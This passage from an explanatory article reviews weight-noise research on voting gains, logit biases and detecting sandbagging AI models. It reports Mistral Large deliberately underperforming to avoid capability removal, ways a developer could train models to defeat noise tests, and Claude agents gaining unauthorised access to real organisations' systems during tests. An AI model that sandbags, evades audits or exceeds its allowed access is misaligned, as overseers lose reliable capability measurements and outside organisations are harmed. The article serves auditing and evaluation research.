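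| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 → 63.6 | 79.8 → 86.7 | 47.0 → 59.5 | 56.4 → 65.2 |

With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that train a model on rewards. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct reached 69.0% with PPO and 68.5% with GRPO. But RandOpt takes a vote among 50 models for each question, while the PPO and GRPO figures come from one model answering once. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from the conventionally trained models, accuracy rose to about 79%. They present RandOpt as a way to study the region around trained weights, not as a better training method.

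### One noised model and a vote of fifty

A vote among noised models can be right far more often than any one of them. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. Most of the answers are wrong, but the most common answer among 50 models is right more than 99% of the time. The table of RandOpt results is therefore little evidence of what one draw of noise does to a model.

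Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, report figures for single noised models. They tested noised copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 200 Countdown questions that had played no part in the selection:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7% |
| Single noised models, drawn at random | 69.4% on average |
| Single noised models, from the selected 50 | 69.7% on average |

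The selected 50 models, voting together, scored about 91% on the full test set, so nearly all of the gain came from voting. The 1.7-point difference between a random noised model and the original is three or four questions out of 200, which could be chance. The best single model beat the original by 11 points on the questions used for selection but by only 2.4 points on new ones, as expected from the best-of-many effect.

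A single noised model may gain more in other settings. Gan and Isola report that the best noised copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct clearly beat the original on four mathematics benchmarks, although it did much worse than the vote. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) presents a method that searches for one strong noised model by using earlier scores to choose the next perturbation.

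### Format or reasoning

A model can lose marks on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its ability. Under the GSM8K prompt, a model must put its final answer after four hash signs, and a strict checker marks a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. If noise makes a model use this format more often, its score rises without any improvement in its arithmetic.

Gan and Isola measured this effect for the vote of 50 noised copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The vote scored 86.7% on the 1,319 test questions. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. About three-fifths of the newly credited answers were thus format corrections. On another 0.7% of the test questions, the original had solved the problem but the vote got it wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from format.

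These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, but it scored 79.8% in the main results. The two analyses evidently marked answers differently, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the marking. RandOpt's gain is 7 points when measured from 79.8%, instead of 31.

Gan and Isola accept that an "expert" in their sense is just a model that does well on a benchmark. In their image generator example, selecting noised copies by how blue their pictures are yields copies that make everything bluer.

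### The same gains without noise in the weights

Dufour and colleagues confirmed the improvements. Using Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they got final accuracies within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks, and 6.8 points higher on Countdown. They doubted the explanation that random noise finds specialized models with weights close to the original's, and tested it by perturbing less and less of the model.

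They first added noise to one transformer block at a time. On Countdown, noise in all the weights had raised the vote's accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%, and noise in any one block produced much of that gain. They then added noise to one component of the first block at a time, such as a single weight matrix. Noise in each component alone produced at least 85% of the gain, and for most components it produced 96% or more.

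Finally, they left all the weights unchanged. For each voter, they drew one random number for every token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the logits whenever the model chose its next token. This bias stayed the same for every token and every question. As in RandOpt, they scored many biases on 200 questions, kept the best 50, and took a vote.

In the small network from the first section, a bias of −3 on label 1 would have the same effect as subtracting 3 from the last activation. Unlike a weight change, it lowers that logit equally on every input. A fixed bias adds no new computation inside the network and changes the label only where the two logits were already close.

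The bias worked about as well as the noise. Dufour and colleagues compared the two on four models and seven tasks, with 5,000 draws and 50 voters each. In 22 of the 28 combinations, the difference was not statistically significant. The bias was significantly better in three, all on math tasks, and significantly worse in three, none on reasoning tasks. The figures below, in percent, are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last column gives the accuracy of 50 votes from the unchanged model, with each token sampled according to its probability.

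| Task | Original | Weight noise | Logit bias | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition mathematics) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

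For this model, ordinary sampling and voting produce most of the improvement, without perturbation or selection. Voting helped much less in Gan and Isola's experiments, where 50 samples from the same model raised its Countdown accuracy only from 64.8% to 66.8%.

Weaker models need the selection step. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.5% by itself, 24.9% with ordinary sampling, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with logit biases. Selection can help only if a voter behaves consistently from one question to the next. A noised model or a fixed bias has the same tendencies on every question, so good results on 200 questions are some evidence that it will do well on the next one. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for each token, so a lucky draw has no bearing on later questions.

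Three of the 22 ties provide little evidence about either method. They come from the chemistry task, where all three Qwen models scored 31.9% with both methods. A model would get exactly the same score by always answering with the most common type of reaction. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 6.3%, so its score rose fivefold without any sign that it had become better at chemistry.

In image recognition, Dufour and colleagues found even less benefit from weight noise. They added noise to copies of a vision model with 6.7 billion weights and retrained each copy's final classification layer. On satellite images from the region where the model did worst, weight noise added 1.0 point of accuracy, while random biases on the class logits added 6.2. A correction calculated directly from class frequencies added 3.7. Much of the gain therefore came from correcting the original classifier, which predicted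 some classes too often and others too rarely.

### The first-order argument

To explain why noise in such different places has similar effects, Dufour and colleagues approximate the logits $\ell$ of a noised model with calculus:

$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(x)\approx\ell_\theta(x)+\sigma\,J(x)\,\epsilon.$$

$J(x)$ is a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each weight, given the preceding text $x$. Wherever the noise enters, its main effect is to shift the logits, and the location determines only the size and pattern of the shift.

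They tested the approximation on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 32 draws of noise. For each draw, they ran the original and the noised model over the same fixed text and found the places where noise changed the most likely next token. They then checked whether the formula predicted the same new token.

| Noise scale σ | Changed tokens that the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
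| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The approximation is good at σ = 0.001, the scale that Dufour and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and still fair at 0.002. But Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005, where the formula misses more than half of the changes. The argument therefore applies better to RandOpt than to the density results. Even at 0.001, small errors can grow when a model writes its own answer, because one mispredicted token can change everything after it. The test used fixed text, so it didn't measure this effect.

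The formula also doesn't imply that a fixed bias would work as well as weight noise, because $J$ depends on the text and weight noise therefore shifts the logits differently on different questions. The evidence that it does comes from the experiment with the biases. Dufour and colleagues also tried combining weight noise with a logit bias, and in nine of twelve cases the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. This suggests that their effects largely overlap.

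Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains don't require specialists near the trained weights, though they don't claim to have shown that none exist there. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, and they note that weight noise might have effects in larger models that a logit bias cannot reproduce. Gan and Isola measured the highest solution densities at 32 billion weights.

### A search across eighteen models

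Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on 18 language models from seven families, but tested noised models individually instead of having them vote. At each of several noise scales, they drew 300 noised copies, scored them on 32 questions, and tested the best 20 on 64 new ones. They called a copy an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points (at least seven more correct answers) on the new questions.

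On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the 20 finalists were experts. The results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Finalists that were experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B | 87% each |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
| Ten other models | At most 3% each |

These percentages count only copies that had already won the first round, so they are not solution densities. They also do not simply rise with model size, since the model with 27 billion weights had far fewer experts than one with 3 billion. A strong model has less room for a 10-point gain, which may partly explain this. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models with the most experts, is from the same family and is the same size as the model that lost so many marks for format in Gan and Isola's analysis. Some of Qwen2.5-3B's experts may therefore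 have improved only by putting the answer in the right place.

Gröger and colleagues ran the same search on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, copying the input or writing in bullet points. They found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and none for French in any model.

They explain the pattern with an experiment on ordinary training. Instead of changing the weights, they trained one vector for each layer and added it to that layer's activations on every input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a LoRA adapter did. They infer that the models could already do the tasks and needed only a small shift into the right state. Random noise would then succeed when the range of suitable states is wide enough to reach by chance.

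To test this, they measured how wide each target was by rotating and rescaling the trained push for each behaviour until it lost half its benefit. The search found no experts for the quarter of combinations with the narrowest targets, and found some for 17% of those with the widest. The trend fits the explanation, but the search usually found no experts even when the target was wide.

The experts on GSM8K partly resembled trained models. Of the questions that an expert newly solved, the trained push also solved 1.36 times as many as chance would predict. When Gröger and colleagues trained a constant push on the experts' own answers, it kept 48% of their improvement. The same procedure applied to the trained push kept 92%. The part of the experts' improvement that the constant push did not reproduce may depend on the input.

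### Reading a higher score

If a model does better on fresh questions after random noise is added to its weights, the original could have scored higher than it did. This does not show that somebody hid the ability. A model can also fall short because it puts its answers in the wrong place, overuses one label, or switches between a good method and a bad one, and random noise can correct any of these by accident.

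Gan and Isola make this point with OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and code are public. Nobody trained it to underperform, yet RandOpt raised its MATH-500 score from 31.3% to 59.3%. They add that RandOpt usually beat plain voting, which they would not expect if a model could answer correctly and only sometimes withheld the answers. Plain voting did much better in Dufour and colleagues' experiments, which weakens the second argument but not the first.

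The OLMo example is also limited, because its large gains come from votes. Among the gains from single noised models, the small ones on Countdown have the best-documented innocent background. The large ones come mostly from Qwen models. Deliberate underperformance on school mathematics would be strange to build into these models, and trouble with the answer format is a far simpler explanation, but the training data are not public, so nobody outside the developer can check.

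A tester can rule out several ordinary explanations with little work. Marking answers without regard to format rules out a mere change in format, and comparing the score with that of a constant answer rules out a gain from repeating one answer. The tester can also add random logit biases to the unchanged model. If these raise its score as much as weight noise does, the improvement is not evidence of anything that only a change to the weights could reach. The model may still have been trained to underperform, however. Dufour and colleagues tested only ordinary models, and if a developer had trained a model to rank wrong answers slightly above right ones, a bias might reverse that ranking just as noise would.

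The most informative comparison is with similar models that have no known reason to hide anything, perturbed at the same noise scales and scored on the same questions. Their gains range from zero to tens of points depending on the model and the task, so no single threshold for a suspicious improvement works for every model and task.

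## Weight noise as a test for hidden capability

Developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is partly by giving it test questions and counting the correct answers. The count is misleading if the model is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A developer might make a model sandbag to avoid restrictions on highly capable models, and a model might also sandbag without anyone intending it. Tice and colleagues proposed using weight noise to find such models. They expected noise to lower the score of a model performing at its full ability and sometimes to raise the score of a sandbagging one.

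### The argument

The argument assumes that noise almost never substantially improves a model that is already performing at its full capability, and that noise will sometimes disrupt the underperformance while leaving the underlying skill partly intact.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the concealment or the skill breaks first. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, but sandbags and scores 20%. After some noise, its skill survives on a share $s$ of the questions and its concealment on a share $c$, independently of each other. Where the skill is gone, the model guesses and is right 25% of the time. Its accuracy is then

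$$A=s\,\bigl[c\times20\%+(1-c)\times80\%\bigr]+(1-s)\times25\%.$$

| Case | $s$ | $c$ | Accuracy | Compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, no noise | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1.0 times |
| Sandbagging, noise mainly breaks the concealment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 2.4 times |
| Sandbagging, noise mainly breaks the skill | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25.5% | 1.3 times |
| Honest, noise breaks some of the skill | 0.9 | 0 | 74.5% | 0.9 times |

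The second row is the case Tice and colleagues hope for. In the third row, the score also rises, but only because guessing scores higher than deliberately answering wrong, so the rise reveals hardly any of the hidden skill.

### How the test works

The tester needs permission to change the weights but doesn't need to see them. An outside auditor could therefore run the test on a developer's computers without ever receiving a copy of the model. Tice and colleagues proceed as follows:

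1. They score the model without noise. Call this score $b$.
2. They choose a seed and score noised models at σ = 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on up to 0.01, beyond which their models became incoherent.
3. They take the highest score, $m$, and compute the improvement ratio $\phi=m/b$.
4. They repeat this with five seeds, which makes 500 noised models for each set of questions.

They describe the final result as the highest ratio among the five seeds, but they also report a standard error for most results, which makes more sense if the published ratios are averages over the seeds.

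### Models told to answer badly

In most of the experiments, the prompt included an instruction to underperform. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for example, were instructed to get about three quarters of multiple-choice questions wrong. For comparison, the same models were also instructed to answer accurately. The table gives some of the improvement ratios. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

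| Model | Questions | Told to do its best | Told to underperform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC (school science) | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-small | WMDP | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3-medium | ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU (exam questions) | 1.03 | 1.56 |

Across all of Tice and colleagues' experiments, the highest ratio for an honest model was 1.143 and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.178, so a cutoff between these values would have classified both models in every pair correctly. Single seeds were less reliable. A full one-seed sweep of a sandbagging model produced a higher ratio than every sweep of its honest version in 82% of cases overall, but in only 58% on GSM8K.

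The instructions to underperform were often longer than the ordinary ones. To check that the extra length didn't cause the difference, Tice and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt that capped its share of correct answers at $x$%, and varied only $x$. The model's score changed to match. Noise then raised the score by more than 10% whenever $x$ was below 70, and had little effect above that, where the cap was close to the model's normal score of about 75%.

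A ratio is hard to interpret without the starting score. Phi-3-medium has the most impressive ratio in the table, 10.29, but no model can score above 100%, so its score without noise was at most 9.7%. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score this far below chance shows, even before any noise is added, that the model can recognise right answers and is avoiding them.

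Luck also raises the ratio more when the starting score is low. In the earlier example of 500 noised models with unchanged ability, if the original model answers 75% of 100 questions correctly, the best noised model would score about 87% on average, a ratio of 1.16. If the original could only guess among four options, the best would average about 39%, a ratio of 1.55, even though the model has no hidden capability. The low ratios of the honest models suggest that the effect is smaller in practice, but those models also started from higher scores than the sandbagging ones. A fairer comparison would add honest models that are bad at the questions and test the best noised version of each model on new questions.

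The largest gains were not due to luck. When Tice and colleagues tried up to 100 seeds at one noise scale, some sandbagging models scored nearly as high as the honest version. The most effective noise scale ranged from 0.0004 for Mistral 7B on MMLU to 0.0052 for a mathematics model on GSM8K, so a tester who tried only one or two scales could easily miss the effect.

### Models with a password

A prompt that asks for wrong answers is a weak imitation of sandbagging, because the tester could delete the prompt. A password-locked model is more realistic because its developer has trained it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so the concealment is in the weights.

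Tice and colleagues tested two such models, applying noise through LoRA adapters. A locked version of DeepSeek Math 7B had an improvement ratio of 5.0 on GSM8K without the password and 1.00 with it. A version of Mistral 7B that hid its knowledge of WMDP had ratios of 3.12 and 1.01, respectively.

These results are better evidence for the method than the prompted ones because the honest and sandbagging versions here have identical weights and nearly identical prompts. The ratio of 5.0 is still imprecise, with a standard error of 1.67, and a rise from 2% to 10% would give the same ratio as one from 16% to 80%.

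### Underperformance that nobody asked for

The only case of a model underperforming without being told to involved Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. Tice and colleagues adapted the setting from an earlier experiment in which several commercial models had sandbagged. In the system prompt, the researchers ask the model to show its maximum capabilities on some arithmetic questions. While opening files to find the questions, the model comes across a note from the developer, who warns that if the model scores above 5%, they will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

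Mistral Large answered 20 of 30 GSM8K problems correctly (66.6%), and two noised models answered all 30 correctly. If a model had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem, it would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one perfect score in 500 attempts would be about 0.3%. In a control experiment, the note threatened the model with retraining if it scored below 95%. The improvement ratio was 1.075, which fits a rise from 28 correct answers to 30.

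Noise clearly changed the model's behaviour here, but a tester wouldn't have needed it to find the problem. Mistral Large wrote out its reasoning before answering, and in one example it planned to "provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range". The model also returned to full performance when Tice and colleagues deleted a short phrase from the system prompt saying that answers were monitored.

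The two noised models with perfect scores never mentioned the note's incentives in their reasoning, so the noise may have made them pay less attention to the note without damaging anything that specifically produces wrong answers. The same explanation could apply to the models that were prompted to give bad answers, because a model that follows instructions less closely will also be worse at following an instruction to answer badly. It can't explain the results for the password-locked models, whose prompts contained no such instruction.

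### A classifier and its error rate

Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to label a model as honest or sandbagging from the improvement ratio alone. They trained it on all but one of the models, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each model. Its average accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier. The decision-tree classifier's accuracy fell to 84.6% with one seed instead of five.

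A test's accuracy in an experiment where about half the cases are sandbagging can give a false impression of how well it would work in practice. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 10 are sandbagging, and the classifier is right 96.2% of the time for both sandbagging and non-sandbagging models. It flags nearly all of the 10, but also about 38 of the other 990, so only about one in five flagged models is sandbagging.

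Tice and colleagues argue that the performance gains under noise are distinctive enough to signal hidden capability without an honest model for comparison. This matters because an auditor normally has no honest version of the suspect model. The argument assumes that honest models almost never improve under noise, but the honest models they tested were a favourable sample, since all were capable and were prompted to answer accurately.

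### A replication, and what the noise changed

The small replication mentioned earlier, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, added weight noise to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had been told to be much less capable at mathematics than normal. The score rose towards the model's normal level for some of the 10 seeds but not for others.

When the model failed in the replication, it had most often skipped the step-by-step working and written only a final answer, which amounted to a guess. Across the noised models, accuracy was closely related to how often the answer began with "ANSWER:" rather than reasoning. When told to do its best, the model rarely skipped the reasoning, however much noise there was.

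For this model, noise mostly worked by changing the first few words of the answer, a small change that a random bias on the logits might produce just as well. A few failures were subtler. In one problem, a sea monster rises once every hundred years, but the model calculated as if it rose every year. An error like this doesn't depend on the opening words, and it is less obvious that noise would correct it.

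### Noise in the activations

Related experiments have added noise to the activations instead of the weights, with modest results. In one set from 2025, noise in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the model more likely to admit that it had used a hint to solve a problem. The model also answered more sums correctly with noise after a prompt had told it to answer like a toddler who can't count. That improvement was clear when the model had to answer at once and only moderate when it could reason first.

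A password-locked mathematics model was much harder to unlock. On 32 problems, adding noise to the activations didn't improve the model's performance when it always chose its most likely token. When it sampled its tokens at random, the best of 100 noise vectors improved performance only slightly. Weight noise achieved a ratio of 5.0 on a locked mathematics model, but these 32 problems came from a harder collection, so the comparison doesn't show that weights are the better place for noise.

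Auditors have also tried noise on a model with a hidden goal. They added the same random vector to a middle layer's activations at every token while asking the model questions, such as what could explain its strange behaviour. At the best noise strength they found, about 0.7% of its answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise. An auditor would still have to read about 140 answers for each revealing one, and recognise it among the other odd things a noised model writes.

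The auditors' model was an especially difficult case because its developer had trained it not to reveal the goal. Such training may make avoiding the topic almost automatic. If noise disrupts long chains of reasoning more than simple automatic responses, it would work best on a model whose underperformance depends on reasoning while it answers, as Mistral Large's did, and worst on one that has learned to underperform automatically.

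### Disrupting selected parts of a model

Noise disrupts a model indiscriminately, but the method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) switches off selected parts of it. The method first runs the same model with one prompt that asks for correct answers and another that encourages wrong ones. It then compares how the activations of the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, vary together under each prompt. Finally, it switches off the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model is sandbagging.

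Niyigaba and colleagues tried this on four models with 20 to 70 billion weights. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, switching off the selected heads recovered more performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It never lowered the honest version's performance by more than 1.25 percentage points. Random disruption is therefore an inefficient way to break concealment when an auditor knows something about where it occurs. But selecting the heads requires a prompt under which the model answers honestly, and an auditor who has such a prompt can use it to measure the capability directly.

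### The auditing-game test

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic found a much weaker effect in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In the study's main game, one team had to identify the sandbagging models that another team had made. The researchers tried weight noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

They first checked their version of the method, which adds noise through LoRA adapters, on models prompted to underperform. The improvement ratio was typically about 2, in line with the earlier results. They then tested two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, with and without the password. The ratio averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well.

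The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but of little use for judging a single case. If the ratios follow bell curves with these averages and spreads, a randomly chosen sandbagging case has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one only about two-thirds of the time. A cutoff of 1.16, which would have separated every pair in Tice and colleagues' results, would catch roughly 28% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 5% of the honest ones.

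The ratios were small partly because Cedar and Oak often had less hidden capability. The table shows the ratio that noise would produce if it restored exactly their performance with the password, calculated from their scores in another part of the study.

| Model and task | Without password | With password | Ratio for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
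| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (cybersecurity) | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

On BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, noise brought Cedar to a ratio of about 1.25, which is full recovery, perhaps helped a little by chance. A model that hides only a small part of its ability cannot produce a large ratio, however well the test works. But full recovery would give an average ratio of about 1.48 over these five cases, and the researchers measured only 1.094, so on most tasks the noise also failed to restore much of what the models were hiding.

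The method had as much trouble with cases where the model was not sandbagging. Oak improved significantly on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, although the team that trained it had not meant it to underperform on either. The researchers also describe tic-tac-toe as a task on which Oak sandbags, and cite its improvement there as a sign that the method can work on longer tasks. Elsewhere they write that Oak sandbags only on Intercode CTF. If so, the tic-tac-toe result is another false alarm.

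To find out what the ratio measures, the researchers compared it with how far each model's performance had fallen below that of the original Llama model it was made from. The ratio tended to be larger for models that had fallen further (r = 0.74), and the trend was about the same with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects underperformance whether or not anyone intended it.

Part of that correlation arises because both quantities are calculated from $b$. If $o$ is the original model's score, the fall is $o-b$ and the ratio is $m/b$, so a $b$ that is low by chance would raise both. This weakens the evidence that noise measures the size of the shortfall, but it doesn't affect the observation that models also improved when they had the password.

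### Honest models that improve

Random searches around ordinary models lead to a similar conclusion about the premise that honest models almost never improve when noise is added. In the experiments by Gröger and colleagues described in the previous section, single noised copies of some models beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on new mathematics questions. With a gain that large, the copy's accuracy is at least 1.11 times the original's, or at least 1.2 times if the original scores 50%. Gains this large were common for a few Qwen models and rare for most others.

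The difference between model families may explain why the premise seemed sound at first. Tice and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek models but no Qwen models. Their largest honest ratio, 1.143, came from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. On the same benchmark, Gröger and colleagues found a moderate number of improved copies of the related Llama 3.1 8B.

Gan and Isola argue that the Qwen models they improved were probably not sandbagging, because even a very small one improved and they consider strategic underperformance to be mainly a property of larger models. In one comparison, their method raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 39.9% to 61.2% on GSM8K. This gain comes from a vote among many noised copies, so it is not directly comparable with an improvement ratio. The argument from size doesn't exclude the possibility that a developer trained a small model to underperform.

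The premise therefore holds for many models, but exceptions are not rare, and an auditor can't tell in advance whether a given model is one. A large ratio is a good reason to investigate further, for example by trying other prompts or training the model briefly on correct answers. In the auditing game, training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, although it sometimes improved the honest models too.

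### Sensitivity as a sign of misalignment

EleutherAI tried measuring how much weight noise changes a model's behaviour, instead of whether it improves the model's score. The researchers reasoned that a model engaged in deep strategy might be more sensitive to small changes in its weights. They tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their users wouldn't want.

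POSER had already found that noise in the activations distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones well. EleutherAI reproduced this by adding a random vector to the activations of the 15th layer at increasing strengths. At high strengths, the misaligned models' output probabilities moved further from their normal values than the aligned models' did.

With weight noise, the difference almost disappeared and its direction reversed, with the misaligned models on average slightly less sensitive than the aligned ones. EleutherAI measured this with its local-volume software, which it used to find how far the weights could move in random directions before the outputs changed by a set amount. The measure separated the two groups poorly, whether high or low sensitivity counted as suspicious. Confining the weight noise to the 15th layer didn't make the two methods agree, and neither did measuring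 the change in behaviour the same way for both.

The researchers also used local volume to look for individual inputs on which a model behaves anomalously. They measured how often a random anomalous input gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. Treating inputs with a small local volume as suspicious gave 38%, which is worse than guessing. A more elaborate version reached 57%, and a method that simply looks for unusual activations reached 76%.

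These experiments don't contradict the password-locked results, because none of the POSER models had a hidden skill for noise to recover, but they weaken the broader idea that strategic behaviour is easy to disturb by changing the weights. However, activation noise worked only at high strengths, while the weight noise was set to change the outputs slightly, typically by a KL divergence of 0.01. Stronger weight noise might separate the models better, or it might just damage them all.

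### Whether a model could notice the noise

A sandbagging model might behave differently if it could recognise that a tester had altered it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed two sentences to each of eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights, added Gaussian noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked the model which one it was. With strong enough noise, every model reached an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%.

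The models could do this at noise levels that left them otherwise competent. Llama 3.1 8B started to locate the noise just above σ = 0.003, and it continued to answer simple questions about the sentences correctly up to about 0.010. (These values describe noise in activations and aren't comparable with noise scales for weights.)

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest noise in the usable range, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. Control questions with known answers, such as whether the sentence was in French, ruled out that noise simply makes models answer yes to any question. Two Qwen models could also distinguish, to some extent, Gaussian noise from dropout, which sets random activations to 0.

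Weight noise would be harder to recognise in at least one respect. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed only the target sentence, so the model processed the question normally and could compare the two. Weight noise affects the whole prompt and the answer, leaving no undisturbed text for comparison. But the noise is the same for every token, and a model might detect a constant distortion in some other way. The experiments don't settle this. They also required only one-word answers, so they don't show whether a model would change its strategy after noticing noise.

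Recognition would help a sandbagging model only if it could still hide its capability after noise was added. A developer who wanted to cheat could train the model to underperform on noised copies of its weights. Liu and colleagues gained little from ten steps of this kind of training when they tried to strengthen refusals, but a cheating developer could run many more.

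## What test incidents show about isolation

Every draw of weight noise produces a model that nobody has used before. Most of the altered models described so far could do little harm, because they only output labels or text. Testers have stronger reasons to isolate a capable model that uses tools.

The main reason for isolation is that nobody knows how an altered copy will behave. Noise can remove a refusal but leave other abilities intact, and such a copy could do real damage if its software let it run commands or send messages, whereas an image classifier with the same amount of noise can only mislabel pictures.

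A model may also need isolation because its weights are secret. Slight noise barely changes what a large model can do, so a thief would gain almost as much from a noised copy as from the original. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) warns that anyone who steals the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. This reason for isolation doesn't apply if the developer has published the weights. A company may want to keep a small classifier secret, but the theft of one would rarely endanger the public.

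Finally, a damaged copy of a network of any size could reach users by accident, because a weight file with noise in it has the normal format and loads without an error. Careful file handling is enough to prevent this, so a small image classifier doesn't need an air gap.

### An isolated run, step by step

The procedure below would suit a secret or potentially dangerous model. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing one bit of a 14-gigabyte weight file changes the code completely, so two files with the same code are almost certainly identical.

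| Step | Use for safety | Use for reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash the original weight file and store the hash elsewhere | Makes later tampering visible | Identifies the exact model |
| 2. Carry a copy to the isolated machine and check its hash | Keeps the test away from connected systems | Detects copying errors |
| 3. Log the seed, σ, noise formula and software versions | None | Lets another tester rebuild the noised model |
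| 4. Load a fresh copy and add the noise | None | Keeps rounding errors from earlier draws out of this one |
| 5. Run a fixed test offline | Confines whatever the copy does | Gives every copy the same questions |
| 6. Export only the scores | Keeps weights and harmful text on the machine | None |
| 7. Delete the noised copy | Leaves no damaged copy to leak or to mistake for the original | None |
| 8. Hash the original again | Catches a damaged file before anyone uses it | Confirms that the original stayed the same |

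Step 4 is necessary because subtracting the noise doesn't restore bfloat16 weights exactly. Deleting the noised copy in step 7 loses nothing, since the tester can rebuild it from the log. Keeping 500 noised copies of a 7-billion-weight model would take 7 terabytes, and each copy would need as much protection as the original. SecurityWeek reports that guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners also recommends planning for the secure deletion of an AI system's components.

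Exporting only scores can mislead, as it did when gibberish counted as compliance in the refusal experiments. The tester therefore has to score the answers in several ways on the isolated machine, and somebody should read a sample there. If another language model judges the answers, it has to run on the isolated machine too, which rules out judges available only over the internet.

Even the log can be sensitive, because anyone who has the original weights can use it to rebuild a specific noised model, including one that no longer refuses harmful requests. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes a similar problem with research know-how, some of which people can share in a brief conversation.

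Published weight-perturbation studies don't appear to report using air gaps. Most had little need for them because they tested small classifiers or language models with published weights, mostly on fixed questions.

### Isolation failures in 2026

The clearest recent evidence on how isolation fails comes from cybersecurity tests of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody has reported that any of these tests involved weight noise, but they used the kind of model that most needs isolation.

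Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company had meant to run offline on its Claude models. A partner company, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

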